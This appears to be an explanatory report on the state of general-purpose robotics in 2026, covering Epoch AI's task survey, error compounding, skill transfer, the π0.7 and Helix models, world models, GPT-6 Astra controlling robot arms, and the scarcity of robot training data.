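Computer vision has improved greatly, but a robot must do more than label a scene. To take a jar from a crowded cupboard, it must pick out the right one, decide where to grip it and remove it without knocking over the others. Newman considers this unsolved, along with choosing where to step on a cluttered floor.

Holson came to value language models as a starting point for robot models. A robot model that starts from a language model already has some idea of what teapots and water are, so its training on making tea can concentrate on movement. Planning once seemed the natural job for language models because they can list the steps for making tea, but this didn't impress Holson, since the hard part is picking up the teapot and filling it.

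Replanning is harder than planning because the robot has to notice that something has gone wrong, such as a stuck bolt or a child running into the kitchen. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model (VLA). Newer models were better at recognizing when a proposed action would fail and less likely to approve everything. Overall, the supervised robot still did worse than the VLA alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest models did help on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

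A robot also needs memory to do a long job, for example to know whether it has already salted the soup. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system that lets its models do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Newman's examples of real autonomy include plumbing a bathroom and repairing an engine, which take far longer.

A robot needs context, meaning knowledge of a particular place and the people in it. In a home, it has to find out where the family keeps its supplies and how each person likes their food. In a nursing home, it would need to know whether a hitch in a resident's step is normal for that resident or the start of a fall. Software agents also fail when they lack context, but someone can often give them the missing document, whereas a robot would have to learn much of what it needs by watching.

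### Epoch AI's assessment of 14 tasks

The most systematic survey of these abilities is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It assesses how well autonomous robots could do 14 tasks as of February 2026. Rivière and Denain chose tasks that mattered economically, used skills with other applications and had enough evidence to assess. For each task, they examined the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of the best robot of any shape. They excluded robots that follow a script or depend on teleoperation, which rules out most industrial robots. They then placed each task in one of five categories.

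- **Early research:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in the lab:** robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints.
- **Validated in the lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the job in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the job commercially, with proven economic value.

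| Task | Category | What robots had done by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat and made a sandwich, but never learned new recipes from a few examples |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits | Plugged connectors into exposed ports, but not inside a cramped case |
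| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Used keys, earphone cases and shoelaces, without transfer to new ones |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Completed the task, but spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but never did the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | Carried bags, but never took one out of an indoor bin and closed it |
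| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Reached about 95% accuracy in an uncut one-hour run |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Succeeded on 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Tidied and made beds in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Carried airport passengers between floors in autonomous wheelchairs |
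| Deliver food | Pilot | Made paid deliveries on wheels and by drone in small zones |
| Pick and place varied items | Production | Exceeded 99% reliability in warehouses |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Inspected pipes and seabeds commercially for several years |

The categories depend partly on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. A robot could pass at folding laundry even if it took ten times as long as a person. To pass at cooking, it had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. The evidence also varies in quality. The figure for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists, and the underwater rating relies on the assumption that customers would not keep using an unreliable vehicle.

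Even so, robots manipulate objects well in controlled surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. A robot in a kitchen or on a construction site would not have these protections.

The best long-duration result in the survey also came from a simplified setting. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4 per cent success rate. In three months of paid work, the company's robots then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, with a 99 per cent acceptance rate. These results are far better evidence than a short video, but identical towels are much easier to fold than a family's laundry.

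### Why navigation came first

Production and pilot robots both move around a lot, and three of the four tasks in those categories involve no handling of objects beyond carrying them. Rivière and Denain give three reasons why navigation is easier than manipulation. First, small positioning errors seldom matter, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Second, a moving robot only has to manage contact forces with the ground. Third, navigation skills learned in simulation work better on the physical robot, because the simulator doesn't have to reproduce how a sleeve crumples or a wet plate slips.

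Driverless cars are the largest example, and even they took decades. Brooks writes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that Ernst Dickmanns had an autonomous vehicle on German autobahns in about 1990, and that a Waymo car first drove him along a California freeway in 2012. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

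Thirteen years after that first ride, Brooks could still take a driverless car only in limited zones of a few US cities. By February 2026, Rivière and Denain described self-driving cars as widely deployed, while most manipulation remained in the laboratory.

Even these cars had human help. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that people still monitored every deployed service, usually remotely, and sometimes intervened. A home robot would have a harder job. Homes vary far more than highways, as Scientific American points out, and the robot would also have to handle the objects it found there.

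### How small errors add up

Most chores are chains of actions. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the chore, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A robot that is 95 per cent reliable at each of 20 steps finishes 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of its attempts. With 99.9 per cent reliability at each step, it finishes about 98 per cent.

| Success at each step | 20-step chore | 100-step chore |
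|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

If a robot completes a chore of ten equally difficult steps 52 per cent of the time, the average in the Robot Olympics, the same formula implies that it succeeds at each step about 94 per cent of the time. A robot can therefore look competent for most of a video and still fail at the chore about half the time.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and can't be corrected. If the robot instead notices every failure and can retry once, a step that succeeds 95 per cent of the time fails only when both attempts fail, or 0.25 per cent of the time. The 20-step chore then succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Noticing and correcting mistakes can therefore help as much as avoiding them. But a robot can't undo dropping a glass or burning a sauce, and Rivière and Denain cite such errors as one reason cooking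 is hard.

The arithmetic also helps explain why picking and towel folding reached paying customers early. Each towel is a fresh start, so an error rate of 1 per cent spoils 1 towel in 100, whereas a mistake while cooking can spoil everything that follows.

Brooks's rule of thumb, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes it, is that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations before it works 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. The rule is based on one roboticist's experience rather than a data set. Robots did Holson's chores much sooner than he expected, but those were demonstrations, and the rule is about the improvement that follows them.

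### Transfer to new places, objects and bodies

Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new tasks and settings as the main bottleneck. A factory can keep everything in a fixed place, but a home robot needs to handle changes, such as new pans, without retraining. In most demonstrations, the robot had trained for the same task in the same setting. By February 2026, the exceptions were laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and an earlier model had tidied homes outside the roughly 104 in its training data.

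Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, agrees about the bottleneck. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), he thinks a well-trained model can succeed almost every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Holson names reliability and safety instead, but his example is a robot that might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Much of what he calls unreliability is therefore a failure to transfer skills to new conditions. He also says that each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

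This makes a success rate hard to interpret without knowing what the robot trained on. The 88 per cent failure rate in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) comes from Stanford's AI Index. It is compatible with 95 per cent success on T-shirts, because a robot can be excellent at a chore it has practised and very poor at most others. Measuring how well a general-purpose robot performs would require testing it on chores that nobody had prepared it for.

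Skills also transfer poorly between robots with different bodies. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University compares a fixed laundry robot with a humanoid. The fixed robot can reach across a table, while the humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling. One robot can pass on what a shirt looks like and what counts as a good fold, but the other must still learn its own movements.

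### Speed, energy, safety and cost

Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But to match an eight-hour worker in that time, a robot can take at most 2.5 times as long as a person. One that takes four times as long does only five hours' worth of human work. Speed matters less at home, where a robot that needs half an hour for the laundry can do it while everybody is out.

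Reported speeds also deserve checking. Rivière and Denain put DYNA's napkin folding at about 60 per cent of human speed. But DYNA folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, so their figure implies that a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin, and most people need less time than that.

Limited battery life makes it difficult for a robot to work a 20-hour day. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. UBTECH's humanoid Walker S2 can swap its own battery, which solves the problem in a factory that keeps charged spares.

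Legs also create a safety problem. A walking humanoid uses powerful motors to keep its balance, and if it falls anyway, its legs may be moving fast enough to injure someone. Brooks points out that small humanoids give a misleading impression of how dangerous full-sized ones are. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and so eight times the energy at the same speed. He advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, which doesn't collapse when it loses power but generally can't climb stairs or step over clutter.

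The humanoids in the Epoch survey ranged from $13,500 for Unitree's G1 to $130,000 for Figure's robot. Rivière and Denain think a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 per cent reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. A weekly cleaner at the US average of $175 a visit costs $20,000 in a little over two years.

Brooks argues that robots will not become cheaper the way computers did. Engineers could halve the current in a digital circuit about 22 times, a roughly 4-million-fold reduction, because the circuit only had to distinguish a 1 from a 0. A robot arm has to lift a real load, and he guesses that today's machines are at most four times heavier than they need to be. This limits savings on materials but doesn't rule out savings from mass production. The nearly tenfold range in humanoid prices suggests there is room for some, though the cheapest and most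 expensive humanoids are hardly equivalent.

### Competitions and deployments from July to December 2026

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, the Tiangong Ultra robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The race tested few of the eleven subproblems, because a running track is flat and predictable. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April, Brooks told Scientific American that people see one impressive performance and mistakenly assume general competence.

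The 21 contests based on workplaces and homes were more relevant. In a hotel, robots had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock a room and make the bed. In the restaurant contest, they had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were off by more than a minute. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) describes robots searching a real fire station for hazardous materials, open valves and a fire extinguisher. Their teams could not fully plan for where these would be.

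The household contest, which had 38 teams, directly tested replanning. A voice prompt interrupted the chores, and the robot had to stop, bring in a parcel and then carry on where it had left off (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). Teams could earn points for tidying the living room, folding clothes, and washing and hanging laundry.

If a person intervened, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its score. A remote-controlled robot with a perfect run could tie with an autonomous one that earned half the points. Medals from these contests don't prove that a robot was autonomous unless the organizers also publish how each robot was operated.

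The contests show what organizers think a useful robot should do, but the robots' performances were uneven. Newman watched a handful of videos from the games and saw some impressive feats, many spectacular failures, and little that addressed most of the challenges on his list. In October, Fung wrote that no robot system could reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket to ironing. Neither account justifies putting any household task in a higher category than Epoch AI did in February.

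Paid work remains the most demanding test. *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026), a review of the humanoid industry, proposes judging the industry by whether customers repeatedly pay for useful work that robots do without hidden human help. DYNA's towel folding comes close to meeting that standard, though not with a humanoid's range of tasks. On December 3, Popular Science still reported the folding of a single towel as news (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*).

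## How do robots learn skills that carry over to new tasks?

Engineers used to train a separate network for each robot skill, so learning to fold towels didn't help a robot close drawers. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language model trained on images and robot data to produce robot actions directly. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the model that first did many language tasks without separate training for each. RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model (VLA), and developers of general-purpose robots have since built many more. Robots still lack the ability to transfer skills to new tasks, and these developers hope broad training will provide it.

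### From an instruction to a movement

Physical Intelligence released a VLA called π0.7 in April 2026. It has two connected networks with about 5 billion parameters in total (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The larger is Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model already trained on text and images. The smaller, an "action expert" with 860 million parameters, generates the robot's movements.

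Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen.

1. A planning model with the same design turns the instruction into a subtask, such as "open the fridge door".
2. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and a few from the preceding seconds. The robot also reports the positions of its joints.
3. The larger network processes the images, joint positions and text together.
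4. The action expert reads the larger network's internal activity and generates the next 50 positions for every joint, which on most of the company's robots cover one second.
5. A simple controller moves the joints towards those positions. After 15 or 25 steps, the robot switches to a new set based on fresh images.

For a robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers, each set contains 700 numbers. The model takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds to produce a set, while the arms continue with the previous one.

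During training, errors in the action expert's output adjust only the action expert, which protects what the larger network has already learned. The larger network learns about movement by predicting actions written as tokens, much as it learned to predict words. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid with a similar split between a slow model that interprets the scene and a fast network that sends 200 commands a second.

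### How flow matching produces an action

A network trained to predict each movement directly can fail when people demonstrate the same job in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reach round the left of a cup, turning one joint by −30 degrees, and half reach round the right, turning it by +30. A network that minimizes average squared error would predict the average, 0 degrees, and the arm would hit the cup.

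Flow matching avoids this by turning random noise into one of the demonstrated actions. Let *A* be a real action from the training data, *ε* random noise and *τ* a number between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the action and the noise:

*x* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

When *τ* is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when *τ* is 1 it is the real action. The network receives *x*, *τ* and the observations *o*, meaning the images, joint positions and instruction. It learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action, by minimizing the squared error:

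‖*v*(*x*, *τ*, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

Here *v* is the network's prediction. When the robot is working, there is no known *A*. The program starts from fresh noise at *τ* = 0, asks the network for a direction, takes a small step of size *δ* and repeats until *τ* reaches 1:

*x* ← *x* + *δ* · *v*(*x*, *τ*, *o*)

Suppose every demonstrator turned a single elbow joint by 30 degrees, and the noise is −10. In training, the mixture at *τ* = 0.5 is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−10) = 10 degrees, and the correct prediction is 30 − (−10) = 40. π0.7 takes five steps when it runs, so *δ* is 0.2. Starting from −10, a perfectly trained network would predict 40 at every step, moving the value by 0.2 × 40 = 8 degrees each time, to −2, 6, 14, 22 and finally 30.

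In the cup example, the network's early predictions average the two routes because its input doesn't yet favour either one. As *x* drifts to one side, it becomes more likely that the mixture came from a demonstration on that side, so the predictions start to favour that route. Noise that starts above zero ends near +30 and noise that starts below zero ends near −30, so the arm goes round the cup in both cases. π0.7 does this for all 700 numbers together, which keeps the joints coordinated.

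### Labels for good and bad examples

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) described skill transfer as the biggest challenge in robotics. Training on varied data helps, but much of that data is poor. It includes slow or clumsy demonstrations and failures, and a network that copies all of them learns to do the job badly, so developers often discard the worst examples.

Ai and colleagues kept bad examples in the training data and labelled them. A training prompt for π0.7 could include the length of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistake, as well as the task and the current subtask. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent of recordings reached.

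Some prompts also included goal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. An image can show how to grip the handle, which the words "open the fridge door" don't specify. A separate world model with 14 billion parameters generates these images from the current view and the subtask. Generation takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end processors, so the robot keeps working in the meantime.

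The team tested the labels by training eight models on laundry data. Four were trained with labels, on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on the full set, and four were trained on the same recordings without labels. Performance kept improving as the team added worse recordings with labels, but the extra data could make the model worse when the labels were left out.

### What π0.7 could do

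π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on chores from its training data. It made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes as well as models that the company had tuned separately for each job. It generally succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new chores, or on familiar chores with an unfamiliar robot.

In the best-known test, the company had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which it had collected no folding data. It had recorded folding mostly on a robot with two small, light arms, and the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier. With goal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. People steering the small robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms.

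Ten expert operators, who had steered robots for 375 hours on average, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time on the same task. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before, and they had no practice. π0.7 therefore matched skilled people who were new to an awkward machine, and they might well have improved with an hour's practice. The shirt also began flat on the table, which is easier than pulling it from a basket. With only 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 63 to 90 per cent. (Thirty attempts can't produce exactly 80.6 per cent, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

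Other tests checked whether π0.7 followed instructions or just repeated patterns from its training. In the training data, robots clearing a table had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving it from a fridge to a microwave, but only when given the goal images.

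### Recombined skills or close copies?

Physical Intelligence presents π0.7 as an early example of compositional generalization, in which a model combines parts of known skills to do something new. The company's main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had recorded no demonstrations. Its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job when told only to load the potato. The robot did much better when a person talked it through each step, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. After the team trained the planning model on these spoken steps, the robot performed about as well without the coach, though the plan had still come from a person.

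The company searched its data for the source of this ability and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some material in DROID, a public collection of robot data. It says these look quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees about the DROID clip, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The company's robot did almost the same task with a potato.

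Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that remixing known skills is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical benefit is much the same either way.

Recombining skills and reusing close examples bring the same benefit only for chores that have a close match in the data. If household chores combine 50 actions with 200 objects, there are 10,000 possible pairs. A robot that recombines skills needs training that covers each action and each object, which a few hundred well-chosen pairs could provide. A robot that can only reuse close examples needs data on most of the 10,000. A company could collect the first data set fairly quickly, but the second would take many years.

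Physical Intelligence could distinguish the two explanations by retraining π0.7 three times:

- without any recording of an air fryer, including the DROID clip
- without any recording of a drawer, basket or similar container that slides open
- without an equal amount of unrelated data, as a control

If π0.7 recombines skills, removing the air fryer examples should do little harm, because it could still learn to pull a handle and put food in a container from other examples. Removing every example of something that slides open should do much more harm. If π0.7 depends on close examples, removing the air fryer examples should be enough to make it fail. The model has also learned about air fryers from the internet, so a stricter test would use a newly invented appliance with an unfamiliar mechanism.

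In one related test, the company removed the 20 per cent of its robot data with the most varied tasks. This hurt performance on new chores far more than removing a random 20 per cent. But varied data contains more skills to combine and is also more likely to include a close match to a new chore, so the result fits either explanation.

Shirt folding is better evidence of recombination than the air fryer, because the company knows which of its own robots it used to record folding. The model had been trained on the task and the robot separately and had to combine them. An experiment with eggs has the same advantage. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on recordings of robots putting eggs into cartons and on videos of people sorting eggs by colour. Only the human videos showed the sorting rule. Models with varied robot training could apply that rule, while models with narrower robot training gained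 much less from the videos. In both experiments, though, the model had to make only one new combination of things it had already learned.

### Broad training compared with specialists

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute compared models trained on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks with specialists trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison was unusually careful, with 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real trials were run in random order, and the people running them didn't know which model was in control.

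After further training on a particular task, the broadly trained models outperformed the specialist models and coped better with changed conditions. They could learn a new task with a third to a fifth as much data. Without further training, their results were mixed. Seemingly minor choices, such as how to scale the data, sometimes mattered more than the design of the network, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between models from different companies.

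π0.7 needs less task-specific training than the Toyota models did, but its maker hasn't abandoned such training. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, announced a service through which customers upload their own data and adapt the company's latest models to their robots. Broad training had made each new job cheaper to teach, and customers still had to teach it.

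### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. Its humanoids picked up toys, made beds and folded towels in rooms where the company had collected no data. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole job in time and nobody had to intervene for safety. Leaving one of the 13 to 15 toys on the floor counted as a failure.

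The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to GeekPark's *Figure AI claims to have found a scaling law for robots* (2026). They made the bed in 67 per cent of trials, folded the towels in 62 per cent and put away all the toys in 40 per cent. Helix 2.5 had first learned from Figure's recordings of people's everyday activities. A version without this training succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Figure's previous model did for a comparable skill.

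Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning without prior examples. Tencent Technology's *Figure rented 30 homes to test its robots' housework* explains that the term applied only to the homes and objects. Figure had already trained the robots elsewhere on all three chores. The test therefore measured transfer to new homes and objects, and it gives little evidence of whether a robot can do a new chore.

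The data may also have included many examples close to the tested tasks. ifanr's *Figure sends robots into strangers' homes* (2026) reports that no tested task made up more than 1.9 per cent of the recordings of people. But Figure says it collects about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9 per cent of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours.

Two competitors criticized the results. One of them, Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoids, said the results proved that robots that learn by imitation can't generalize, because a general skill should work everywhere and every time. That definition is unusually strict. The success rate rose from 9 to 56 per cent when Figure changed only the earlier training, so something useful must have carried over from the recordings of people.

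Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, made the stronger objection that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Few people would leave a robot unsupervised around children or fragile objects if it failed 183 times out of 420. Sunday reports that its own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent. Figure's robot succeeded in 62 per cent of its towel trials, but each trial required folding four towels in a row, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If the towels were equally difficult and failures independent, its success rate per towel would be about 89 per cent, still well below Sunday's figure.

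### Practice on real and simulated robots

People giving demonstrations seldom make the mistakes that robots make, so a robot that only imitates them can drift into situations its training never covered. Reinforcement learning helps because the robot learns from its own attempts, including the bad ones.

Physical Intelligence used this method for π∗0.6, introduced in November 2025. A second network learned to estimate how far the robot was from finishing a job. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than expected, the training program labelled it as good. The robot model learned from both good and bad actions and was then prompted to produce good ones. People also took control during practice to correct some errors. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs an hour and failed about half as often.

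This kind of practice makes a robot better at a chore it can already attempt and that someone can score, but by itself it doesn't teach the robot other chores. Physical Intelligence added recordings of π∗0.6's practice to the training data for π0.7, which is how that one general model matched several specialists.

Practice costs far less in simulation than on real robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that learned in more than 200,000 simulated environments before Figure moved it to real robots. Engineers usually vary the friction, weights and motor strengths in such simulations, so that the real robot's properties fall within the range the controller trained on. They can also vary the robot's body. A controller trained on many simulated bodies can't just memorize the right movements for one of them, so it has to learn to adjust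 to each body by sensing how the joints respond. Training in simulation suits walking and balance better than handling cloth or food.

Another approach is to collect demonstrations without a robot. *RDT2* trains a model on more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device. The model is designed to control different robot arms without retraining for each one.

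### LeCun's case for planning with a world model

A VLA produces the movement that a demonstrator would probably have made, without having to predict its effect. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun argued for planning instead. A world model would predict the results of possible actions, and a program would search for the sequence whose predicted result came closest to the goal. Engineers have long planned rocket trajectories this way, using known equations for a rocket's motion. Nobody has such equations for a crumpled dishcloth, so the world model would have to learn from experience how one behaves.

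If a world model can predict what happens when a robot pulls, pushes or lifts, the robot could use those predictions for many chores without new demonstrations for each goal. Meta tested this idea with V-JEPA 2 (2025), a world model from the group LeCun then led. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Given an image of the goal, a robot using the model could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that weren't in its training data. The model needed about 16 seconds to choose each action, and the tasks were much simpler than folding a shirt.

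VLA developers have adopted part of LeCun's proposal. The world model in π0.7 generates an image of the desired result, which helps the robot choose its movements, but it doesn't predict the effect of a particular movement, such as whether pulling a plate will tip over the glass beside it. World-action models go further by predicting the coming scene and the robot's actions together. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a world-action model called DYNA-2, trained on more than a million hours of first-person video.

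Results so far don't show that LeCun's approach is better. VLAs have done longer and more delicate jobs than robots that plan with world models. In *Will GPT-6 Astra crush embodied AI?* (Hu, 2026), Wang Qian, founder of the robotics company X Square Robot, points out that video generators have become very good without giving robots a matching advantage in control. The air-fryer test also counts against LeCun's argument. π0.7 failed alone but improved when a person listed the steps, which means that much of what it lacked was a plan in words rather than a better prediction of how the drawer would move.

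### Controlling robots with a general model

In September 2026 people began connecting robot arms to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, and *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the result after five iterations as astonishingly good. Astra can also learn from examples in its prompt, without retraining. Researchers from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University use this ability in a method called RoboICL, which shows the model a few demonstrations just before a task and keeps a record of what the robot has done since (Jiqizhixin, *Learning after one look*, 2026).

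Astra was much better at choosing where to move than at controlling contact. Jiqizhixin's *Is the OpenAI of robotics OpenAI itself?* (2026) reports that it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It was also too slow to send a four-legged robot 50 commands a second, and the robot walked for only five seconds. Mu's *When GPT-6 can make a robot pick up chopsticks* (2026) reports that the roboticist Xu Huazhe found a similar pattern. Astra could pick up chopsticks, turn them and hand them over, but it couldn't stack boxes, fold clothes or use the chopsticks to move things.

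In a small test by the data company Toloka, Astra chose and handled the right object 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional control program. Each attempt cost about $5 (Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*), which would be far too expensive for simple chores such as picking up a sock, though the price may fall quickly.

Wang says that OpenAI bought large amounts of robot data and included some in Astra's training. If he is right, Astra's success came partly from training on robot data, and not only from skills that carried over from text, images and software. Wang's company competes with OpenAI in this field, so he has a reason to stress the value of robot data.

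Astra can work out the steps of a task but handles contact badly, while π0.7 can fold a shirt but needed a human coach to load an air fryer. Several of the developers Mu quotes expect robots to combine a general model that chooses each step with a specialized one that carries it out. A natural experiment would be to replace π0.7's coach with a model like Astra. Anthropic's tests of language models as supervisors suggest that this would help most with chores π0.7 can't do alone, and might make it worse at those it already does well.

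## Is there enough data to train a general-purpose robot?

Language models learned from text that people had already written. No comparable store of robot movements exists, so robot developers have to create their own data. Many now record people instead of robots, and by August 2026 at least one collection of these recordings held more than a million hours.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. He credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Text alone gives almost the same answer. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth 0.75 words, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

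- 15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes
- 45 billion minutes = 750 million hours, or about 86,000 years

The largest teleoperated robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. He wrote that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

The answer depends heavily on the number of robots. Ten thousand robots running continuously for ten years would collect 100,000 robot-years of data. Keeping one teleoperated robot running all week takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the fleet would need about 42,000 operators. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion over the ten years. For comparison, venture capitalists put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in the first 11 months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots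 this year*).

It isn't clear that robots need as many hours of data as language models had. Developers chose to train on 15 trillion tokens, but language models can work with fewer. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens in 2020, or 1,700 years of reading by the same arithmetic. Robot models also usually start from a model already trained on language and images. A four-year-old has been awake for less than two years in total and handles objects better than any robot, though evolution gave the child a head start. Goldberg, however, says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that robots will need much more data than language models because physical work is more complex.

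Hours are also a poor unit for comparing robot data with text. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens. A two-armed robot that receives 14 joint and gripper positions 50 times a second produces 2.5 million numbers in an hour, plus video, but most of those numbers barely differ from the previous reading. An hour in a new kitchen may teach a robot more than a hundred hours at the same table.

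### Where robot data comes from

Teleoperation gives precise data, because a computer can record the position of every joint alongside the video. But each hour of data takes an hour of work to collect. The equipment has become cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* puts the price of a mobile kit with four arms at a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. Cheaper equipment doesn't solve the lack of variety, though. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes teleoperated data as highly redundant and concentrated on a narrow range of tasks and places.

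Simulation can produce data much faster, and it works well for walking and acrobatics. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one controller on about 1,000 simulated humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots, and it then worked on real robots without further training. The sim-to-real gap is wider for manipulation because contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically rough surfaces, which engineers can't easily measure or model. A simulated scene can therefore look perfectly realistic and still get contact wrong. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

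World models can also generate synthetic data. According to NVIDIA's *R²D²*, the company used one to generate robot training data and developed its GR00T N1.5 model in 36 hours, instead of spending months collecting data manually. However, a world model has to learn about contact from recordings, so it may be least accurate at predicting contact, which is where robots most need help.

Simulation can also show a robot what to do without teaching it the physics. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist described a model that had never trained on simulated data (*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*). When researchers gave it a single simulated demonstration, it could do some tasks on a real robot. It had presumably learned how objects behave from the real-world recordings it trained on.

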